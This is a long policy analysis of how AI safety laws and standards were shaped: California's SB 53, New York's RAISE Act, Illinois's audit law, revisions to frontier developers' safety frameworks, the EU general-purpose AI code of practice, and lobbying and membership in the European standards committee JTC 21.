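The coalition got all or part of what it wanted on five of these seven points. This suggests that its letter influenced the changes but doesn't prove it, because the governor's staff may have wanted the same things.

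Some of the coalition's requests were also reasonable. It compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank publishing the positions of its cameras. The change to the whistleblower rules is harder to defend on safety grounds. The committee's staff pointed out that it left outside testers and auditors without the law's protection, although they are among the people most likely to notice a problem.

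Developers also influenced the bill directly. The July amendments excluded companies with annual revenue below $100 million. The staff noted that Anthropic had used the same figure nine days earlier in its proposal for a transparency law. The September amendments raised the threshold to $500 million. Anthropic supported the final bill, while the coalition still opposed it unless the legislature made further changes.

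### New York and Illinois

It is unclear whether New York's RAISE Act still required audits when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The California committee's July analysis describes audits as part of the act, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York initially passed something similar to the Illinois requirement. But the committee's footnote links to an earlier version of the bill than the one that passed, so legislators may have removed the audit clause before the final vote.

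Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after asking for further changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The legislature's version prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. The amended law drops the prohibition and cuts those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. It does not require audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms.

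Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, under an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explains any deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

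Illinois auditors will mainly check whether a company kept its own promises. A developer that promised 40 hours of testing and did 40 would pass, while one that did 390 hours after promising 400 might have to explain itself publicly. California's July draft would have required auditors to report unclear promises, but Levi and colleagues mention no such requirement in Illinois. An Illinois auditor could still raise the problem, because the audit report must include recommendations for improvement.

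Particle News, a news aggregator, reports in *illinois passes bill requiring annual thirdparty audits of frontier ai* that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill and that trade groups criticised it. If so, the two companies accepted in 2026 a stronger version of a clause that California had dropped in 2025, though agreeing to audits is easier for a company that also writes most of the criteria.

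These laws are likely to matter well beyond the three states. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees signs of a consensus forming around published frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

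### Why a binding promise may become a weaker one

Suppose a developer usually gives outside testers 400 hours with each new model, but a rushed launch leaves time for only 350. The developer has broken the law if its framework promises 400 hours, but probably hasn't if the framework promises "appropriate external testing". The law therefore creates more legal risk for developers that make ambitious, specific promises than for those that make vague promises or few.

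A developer can reduce that risk by promising less, writing vaguely or reserving the right to revise its commitments. SB 53 makes revision easy, since a company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The California coalition wanted even more freedom, arguing in its July letter that a developer should not "become beholden" to a safeguard it had published if a better one was available. That is a fair point, but the freedom to revise also lets a developer switch to a worse safeguard.

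Other pressures encourage companies to keep their frameworks strong. Business customers, employees and journalists read these documents, and a company that weakens its framework has to explain why. A detailed framework can also help a developer show in court that it took reasonable care. Anthropic argued in its letter on SB 53 that the law would help too, because without it competition might lead companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs".

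### How three companies revised their frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all revised their frameworks as the laws were taking shape, so the frameworks offer some test of these arguments. All three companies also wrote clauses that let them relax their safeguards if competitors were less careful.

In its version, in force from October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another company had reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Its reason was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

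Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision was broader. Under it, the company's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Unlike Anthropic's clause, the revision doesn't require a competitor to have reached or come close to a dangerous capability.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached more conditions than the others. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

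A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one careful company may achieve little by holding back a model that can help people make weapons if a rival has already released one. But the clauses also make each company's restraint depend partly on its least careful competitor. If every developer had such a clause without a condition like OpenAI's last one, a single reckless release could excuse all of them from holding back.

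The state laws can't have caused these clauses, because all three companies had published them before SB 53 passed. Competition is a better explanation. But the laws do give the clauses legal significance. A developer that uses one to lower its safeguards is still following its own framework, so SB 53 gives California no obvious ground to object.

Other revisions went both ways:

- In March 2025, Anthropic added a second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, covering help to state weapons programmes. In May, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the range of insiders that its security measures had to stop from stealing model weights.
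- OpenAI's April 2025 revision introduced reports on whether safeguards are good enough for a particular model. It also stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangers that the framework tracks.
- Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision added thresholds for harmful manipulation and for models that might resist their operators' control. It also extended some safety reviews to models that the company uses only internally.

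Within five months, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and Google DeepMind added manipulation, a closely related risk, to its own. Both choices would comply with SB 53, which lets each company define its own thresholds.

The largest change came in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's original policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 no longer committed Anthropic to do this alone. It separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic was leading in AI development. The new version also added commitments to publish regular reports on the risks from Anthropic's models, with outside review in some cases, and a plan for improving its safeguards.

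This is consistent with legal risk encouraging developers to promise less, but the evidence for that explanation is weak. Anthropic said that stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued, and it had worried about competitors since at least 2024. The new promises of reports are also hard to explain as simply an attempt to reduce legal exposure, since each one gives the state something else to enforce.

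Anthropic had told legislators that SB 53 would make companies less likely to cut back on safety and disclosure. Five months after the law passed, Anthropic disclosed more but gave up its best-known safety commitment, which the law allowed.

### Two assessments of SB 53

In November 2026, the think tank Carnegie published the most detailed favourable account of SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still uncertain, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave the public exposed. The law lets developers design their own precautions, since they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions so that the government can check it.

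Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" but think California still needs better independent evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. In their view, the state also has yet to decide how detailed frameworks must be. Officials could recover some of what the September amendments removed by insisting on specific descriptions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, is more critical in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, written before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. It too calls SB 53 a good first step, but it argues that the law sets no minimum standard for companies' commitments and has no systematic way to check whether companies keep them. A company could in effect write "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. SB 53 would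 not even require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovered in a model already on the market.

ARI also objects that the law contains no emergency powers and would be hard to update at the federal level, where amending a statute can take years. ARI quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

The two assessments differ most on how much verification SB 53 provides, and ARI has the better case. California receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and employees can report violations, but nobody is regularly required to inspect the companies. The expert group behind "trust but verify" had recommended more, namely third-party assessment by people without commercial ties to developers. The bill's nearest equivalent was the audit clause. Illinois will provide more verification from 2028, but like California, it sets no minimum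 standard.

A company is more likely to publish a long, professional document whose commitments are too loose for anyone to enforce than to state that it does "essentially nothing", as in ARI's example. Such a statement would probably alarm customers and employees and could be damaging evidence in a lawsuit.

### People who moved between developers and policy bodies

The Carnegie report's author list also shows what jobs contributors took after finishing their work on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-writer and former Carnegie president, is now at Anthropic. He was also one of the three leaders of the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out. Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-writer, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53.

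Others have made similar moves. Paul Christiano, who once led a safety research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

None of these moves shows that anyone's advice was biased. Few people understand both frontier models and regulation, so developers, governments and think tanks often want to hire the same ones. A regulator with no staff from the field would also depend more on what developers chose to tell it. The concern would be more serious if someone had been discussing a job with a developer while drafting a recommendation that affected it. The Carnegie list shows where people worked before and after, but not when they began discussing their new jobs.

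## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

California, New York and Illinois largely let developers decide what goes into a safety framework. The EU's AI Act requires more. Anyone who sells one of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must evaluate it, assess and reduce its "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU left it to the code of practice to specify how much testing is enough and whether outsiders have to do any of it.

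The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers severe risks and applies only to the most capable models.

### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office chose thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs, partly because they had no financial interests in the matter. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair, also helped lead the writing of California's expert report. The thirteen split into four working groups, three of which dealt with severe risks.

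They wrote the code in rounds:

- In September 2024, the AI Office closed a public consultation that had drawn 427 submissions. On 30 September it held an opening meeting with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A workshop for developers followed on 23 October.
- On 14 November, the experts published their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 responses.
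- On 19 December came the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which drew 336 responses by mid-January.
- In March 2025, the experts published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and took comments until the end of the month.
- On 10 July, the Commission published the final text, about two months after the deadline in the AI Act.

This was fast for such a detailed document. The chairs warned in the second draft that some parts might be unchanged only because they had not yet had time to revise them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the chairs were struggling with "an insane schedule". Short deadlines are harder to meet for a charity with one policy officer than for a company with twenty.

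### Who could talk to the experts

All participants could comment in writing and attend working group meetings. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

The fullest account of what this meant in practice is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl published in April 2025, between the third draft and the final text. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence on politics. They interviewed people involved in the drafting, some anonymously, and obtained confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Most of the participants they quote come from civil society groups or writers' organisations. The developers' views come from the lobby papers and public statements, so the report doesn't include the companies' own account of the workshops.

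The reported invitation list for the developers' workshops included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. Other participants told the investigators that they couldn't unmute themselves in working group meetings. They submitted questions through an app, voted for one another's questions and reacted with emojis. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, but sources said officials sometimes avoided controversial ones. The same sources said that other participants never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

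In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. They did outnumber developers, but a thousand people reacting with emojis may have less influence than thirty companies meeting with the code's drafters.

Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". The claim about the same channels is hard to accept, since the chairs themselves listed the developers' workshops as a feature of the process. A better defence would be that the workshops were reasonable because the developers would have to carry out the code and knew best which tests were feasible. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise,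 because the AI Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a think tank. Their article gives no source for the claim, and the Commission's denial came two months before the article. If the claim is true, those companies could object to the near-final wording without anyone else being able to respond.

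The investigation also examined three organisations that the AI Office had hired to support the process: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. All had commercial ties to developers. Wavestone, for example, had a contract with Microsoft to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Insiders said the three handled communications and reviewed or summarised participants' comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have influenced the drafters, but the investigators didn't report finding one.

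### Outside assessment

Whether outsiders must test a model before release was among the most contested questions in the safety chapter. The requirement changed in each version:

| Version | What a developer must do before release |
|---|---|
| First draft | Ensure "sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators |
| Second draft | Have outsiders assess a risk if the developer can't show that the model adds nothing to the risk from models already on sale, or lacks the expertise to assess it alone |
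| Third draft | Obtain an outside assessment unless an exception applies |
| Final text | Have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, unless it is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified |

In the second draft, the chairs explained why they had changed the first. Developers had told them that there were too few qualified external assessors, that mandatory assessment might become a system of government approval, and that it could be unnecessary and onerous. Other participants wanted stricter rules. The chairs tried to satisfy both groups by specifying when a developer needed external assessors. They also clarified that a developer could reject the assessors' recommendations, provided it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

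The second draft was narrower than the first but harder to evade, because under the first, a developer could have argued that almost any amount of testing was "sufficient". The second draft would still have covered the most worrying releases. For example, a company whose new model was much better at hacking than anything on the market could hardly have shown that the model added no risk.

The third draft moved back towards stricter requirements. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, considered the draft weaker overall than the first, but noted that opting out of outside assessment had become harder. Industry continued to object. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that mandatory outside assessment went beyond the AI Act and asked the chairs to amend the requirement.

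The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) keeps the requirement and gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search for evaluators. A developer that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. The developer is still the first to judge whether an exception applies, and its report is due at release, so the AI Office may discover a weak excuse only after the model is on sale.

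The outcome differs from California's, where legislators removed the audit clause from SB 53 altogether. But testing a model is a narrower task than auditing a company, and an evaluator couldn't tell from a good test result whether the developer had kept its other promises.

### The list of risks

The code's list of systemic risks determines what every signatory has to assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft made automated research part of loss of control, which left five. The third draft moved discrimination to an optional list.

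The final text lists only the remaining four risks. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a presentation of the code, the speaker called them the risks that signatories have to manage by default.

In their papers on the second draft, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be moved to the optional risks. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies coordinated their positions. The two companies could instead have copied the sentence from a trade association, which would be a looser form of coordination.

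There was a respectable legal argument for the change. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination arguably fails that test, since a crude program that ranks job applicants by postcode may be as unfair as one built on a frontier model. The Act also has separate rules for AI systems used in hiring.

The argument for keeping discrimination on the list is that one model can supply thousands of products. If a model rates certain names lower, the bias may reach every recruiter whose software uses it, and the recruiters can't retrain the model. The second draft made this point when it gave the transfer of discriminatory patterns to "many downstream systems" as an example of the risk.

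A shorter list focused on catastrophe suited Google and Microsoft better than Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. In its *EU AI Act* comments, Hugging Face objected to the four risks that remained on the list. It wanted developers to concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict technology years ahead.

### Fundamental rights

Discrimination was the only fundamental-rights risk with its own place on the mandatory list. The drafts treated privacy, surveillance and other rights more loosely from the start, and their wording changed in both directions:

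- Under the first draft, signatories "may identify" further systemic risks, considering matters such as privacy infringements and fundamental rights.
- In the second, they "commit to considering" risks to fundamental rights, with privacy, surveillance and sexual images of children as examples.
- The third moved these to a list of risks for "potential consideration". A developer had to take one up only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.
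- The final text requires signatories to look for further systemic risks of five types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. Its examples include non-discrimination and privacy.

The first draft already divided risks into a strong and a weak category, and its wording on the weaker category was looser than the second draft's. Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless blames the second draft for the division. The clearest retreat came in the third draft.

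The chairs justified it by saying that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data protection rules. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, counters that existing laws don't deal with the risks that come from the models themselves. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in three of the working groups, said the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

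Both conditions in the third draft come from the Act's definition of systemic risk, not from the chairs or industry. But that definition also names fundamental rights alongside public health and safety, so the chairs could have required more. The final text requires somewhat more than the third draft did. A signatory must look for risks to rights but may conclude that its model poses none serious enough to count as systemic, whereas it must always assess the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

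### Which changes did lobbying cause?

As in California, a change that matches a lobbyist's request may have had another cause. But for some changes to the code, the chairs recorded whose comments they were answering.

| Change | Who asked for it | Evidence of a causal link |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on outside assessment (second draft) | Developers, while others wanted stricter rules | The chairs describe it as a response to both |
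| The safety report is due at release, no longer before the decision to release (second draft) | Developers | The chairs say they were addressing developers' fear of an approval system |
| The safety report need not match the one used inside the company (second draft) | "Some respondents" | The chairs say they removed the requirement because of these comments |
| Discrimination becomes optional (third draft) | Google and Microsoft | The change matches the request, but the chairs gave a legal reason |
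| Weaker duties on copyright (third draft) | Google, Microsoft and other technology companies | The changes match many of the requests |

The chairs' notes are good evidence that developers influenced the second draft, but they don't show that the influence was improper. One argument against requiring companies to give regulators the same reports they gave their own managers was that company lawyers might then insist on approving research into dangerous capabilities before staff began it, which would make everyone less safe. Still, without the requirement, the AI Office lost a simple way to check that companies were telling both the same thing.

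Other revisions made the second draft stricter. It suggested that companies check their frameworks every six months, rather than annually as in the first draft, and it spelled out legal protection for outside researchers who test released models. Brundage thought the drafts were reducing "both overreach and under-reach", and he took this as a sign that the feedback process worked reasonably well.

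The evidence on discrimination is weaker. The result closely matches the request, but an independent drafter might have reached the same result by reading the Act's definition. To settle the question, researchers would need the minutes of the developers' workshops or the chairs' working notes.

Companies may have pushed hardest on copyright. A source at a non-profit told the investigators that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The third draft replaced a duty to check other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. Companies may have used up some of their influence on a chapter that has little to do with severe risks.

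Some of the changes that made the code less precise had no obvious backer. The second draft included performance indicators, such as giving outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The chairs dropped all the indicators from the third draft, saying they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

### Did the code go beyond the AI Act?

The companies' main complaint was that the code demanded more than the law. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft also argued in their papers that it went beyond the Act. The law firm Freshfields, which had no obvious stake beyond its clients' interests, also found in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that the first draft added obligations not in the Act.

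The companies' argument about outside assessment had some merit, because the article of the Act that requires developers to evaluate their models doesn't mention outsiders. Recital 114, an explanatory passage, refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The chairs relied on this recital when they specified when outside assessment was appropriate. Their reading is plausible, but a company could equally argue that the recital lets it choose between internal and external testing.

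The code had to add some detail to the Act, because merely repeating the Act would not have helped companies comply with it. Signing the code was optional.

The US government sided with the companies. In April 2025 its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter that criticised the code as too burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed receiving it. The third draft had by then been out for more than a month, so the letter can't have caused that draft's treatment of discrimination, although earlier American pressure might have played a part. The letter could have affected the final text, but outside evaluation stayed in the code, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025.

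The companies also had leverage because the Commission wanted their signatures. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials had measured success by whether big technology companies signed, which let companies dilute the code by threatening to stay out. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without those companies the code would be "a joke". Yet the Commission had a strong alternative, since it could formally adopt the code for the whole EU, or write its own rules, without any developer's consent.

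### Did it go beyond current practice?

In April 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues published *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, which compares the third draft with what companies had already said they did. For each measure in the draft's sixteen safety and security commitments, they searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, and copied out the relevant passages.

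For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens the claim that the chairs invented a regime nobody in the industry would recognise, and supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the third draft drew largely on company practice.

But Stelling and colleagues did not try to judge whether any company complied with the draft. Their result doesn't show that one did, because a passage can be relevant to a measure while promising much less than the measure requires.

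Even if every measure in the draft had exactly matched an existing company practice, the draft could still have required substantial changes from every company. Suppose a code has ten measures and twelve companies each follow six of them, in different combinations. On average, about seven companies already follow each measure, but every company has to adopt four new practices to comply with the whole code.

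The code seems to require more than companies were already doing. By METR's count, five of the twelve frameworks lacked a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities, which the code requires. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reports that companies typically tested whether a model had reached a capability threshold, while the code also calls for an estimate of the actual risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

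CSET's phrase is probably too strong for the leading developers, several of which already had frameworks, safety reports and some outside testing. The larger change for them was that a regulator could now ask to see the evidence. Almost all of the code's requirements would be new to a company with a two-page framework.

The code also leaves developers with considerable discretion. Each signatory writes its own framework and defines its own levels of unacceptable risk. It has to define these levels in advance, in terms of measurable capabilities, which makes them harder to change just before a launch, but two companies could still choose different levels. The second draft stated that a framework could follow the state of the art without being among the "most thorough, or most conservative".

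### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code at the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta still refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

The Commission's list later grew to 28 companies. A newer version, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has 21. Eight small organisations are no longer listed, and one small company has joined. The safety chapter probably never applied to most of them, so the total is a poor measure of how well the code covers frontier models.

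xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and must meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright in some other way. Its choice is awkward for the theory that companies objected mainly to the cost of safety, although xAI may simply have disliked the copyright chapter more. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code but must still show that its own methods satisfy the Act. Signatories can cite the code, which the Commission and the member states have already judged adequate. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

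Signatories also gained a continuing role by setting up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The thousand other participants have no seat on the taskforce as signatories. Much of the code depends on words such as "adequate" and "qualified", so whoever helps to settle their meaning can make the code stricter or weaker without changing its text.

### Enforcement since August 2026

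For its first year, the AI Office had no power to punish a developer that ignored these rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. At Anthropic's August 2026 revenue rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be nearly $2 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

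The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with the most capable models received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August, but the requests suggested that it now expected companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or complied in another way. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

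According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about safety incidents. Civil society groups were meanwhile urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. Questioning is much less severe than a fine or a ban, but both companies have signed the code, so the Commission's response to their answers will be an early indication of how much signing protects a company.

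## The European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes European standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. These standards cover a frontier model only when it is part of a high-risk product, and most of the duties then fall on the company that sells the product.

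The committee is still one of the better places to study who shapes AI standards, because campaigners, academics and the European Ombudsman (who investigates complaints about EU institutions) have examined how it works. The Commission may also ask CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standard that would replace the code of practice.

### From the Commission's request to a finished standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. A harmonised standard normally goes through six stages:

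1. The Commission asks for it. Its first request for AI standards, in May 2023, covered ten topics, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It issued a new version in 2025, after the AI Act had passed.
2. A working group drafts the text. Its members speak for themselves and their employers, not for a country.
3. National delegations take the strategic decisions at plenary meetings. Each national standards body, such as France's AFNOR, first agrees its position in a "mirror committee" at home.
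4. A public enquiry lets anyone comment on the draft through a national standards body.
5. The national bodies vote on the final text.
6. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, which triggers the presumption of conformity.

Even after that, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

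Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the first AI Act standard to complete this process, on quality management systems, reached the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. That was almost three and a half years after the first request. A draft standard on testing for bias opened for public comment the same month.

By the time the public sees a draft, the working group has usually settled its structure. In Corporate Europe Observatory's January 2025 investigation *Bias baked in*, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a former participant, says drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can therefore offer it as the starting point, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

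### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which also investigated the code of practice, compiled its own by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added others whom colleagues' posts or conference biographies identified as members, and found 143 people in all:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
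| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, while most of the European companies appeared to have one.

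The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts and the investigators could not confirm everyone's membership. They saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online, but consultants seem more likely to do so than civil servants, because they find clients by advertising their expertise.

The European Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's membership. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that one of the committee's task groups had launched in March 2025. By that count, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

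Both counts could be roughly right, depending on how the questionnaire classified consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory's 55% majority combines corporations and consultancies. If the 24 consultants had called themselves independents, corporations would have made up 38% of the 143 people. Consultants don't have to declare publicly who is paying them, so neither count can show how many of them represent a technology company.

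Only the national bodies can vote, so their mirror committees matter at least as much as JTC 21's own membership. The few national lists that Corporate Europe Observatory could find show a clearer industry majority. Companies made up more than half of the French committee, and civil society made up 4%. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. In Britain, which still takes part despite leaving the EU, two of the 89 members came from civil society.

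A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert told the investigators that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". The committee works by consensus, so a chair who sees seven delegates agreeing may mistake this for broad European support. Microsoft employees also regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national body had agreed, but they could help shape it beforehand.

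Membership lists may even understate the influence of large companies. An official on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

### Why other members struggle to take part

Mélanie Gornet, then a doctoral student in Paris, interviewed JTC 21 experts about how they work. She reports in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025) that experts from large companies tend to work in teams because their employers can pay for it. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money for the work. The Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver good standards on time.

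*Inclusive AI governance*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 paper on civil society's role in these standards, had found similar barriers. Participation takes a lot of time, the procedures are opaque and complicated, industry dominates the discussion, and few organisations qualify for a formal place. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

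Small firms have some of the same difficulties. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), drawing on research from 2019, reports that most participants in European standard-setting come from large multinationals with teams of experienced experts, while small firms, charities and academics struggle to contribute effectively. This evidence covers European standard-setting as a whole rather than the AI committee specifically, and Corporate Europe Observatory did not count small firms separately. The Commission seems to accept there is a problem. Its October 2026 proposals to reform standard-setting would increase smaller companies' representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

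Small firms have one powerful position in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). Chairing the group can't make up for absent members, but small firms are better placed than one would expect from the headcounts.

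Large and small companies may also want different things from a standard. A multinational saves money if European standards match the international ones it already follows. A small firm that sells only in Europe gains little from that, and may prefer a short text with clear steps it can follow without hiring a consultant.

### Does membership change what a standard requires?

No study appears to have traced a clause in a JTC 21 standard from a company's proposal to the final text. Researchers would need the working drafts and minutes, which CEN and CENELEC keep confidential. The best available example is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard.

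According to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, American technology companies pushed hard for the EU to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. A Microsoft employee edited both the international text and the European work on the same subject. If the EU had adopted ISO/IEC 42001, companies that had already built their procedures around it would have had little left to do.

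Other experts objected to ISO/IEC 42001's definition of risk. In ISO/IEC standards, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a bank's lending software wrongly rejected some disabled applicants, for example, the international definition would allow the bank to weigh the harm to them against its expected profit from the software. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, raised the separate problem that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products.

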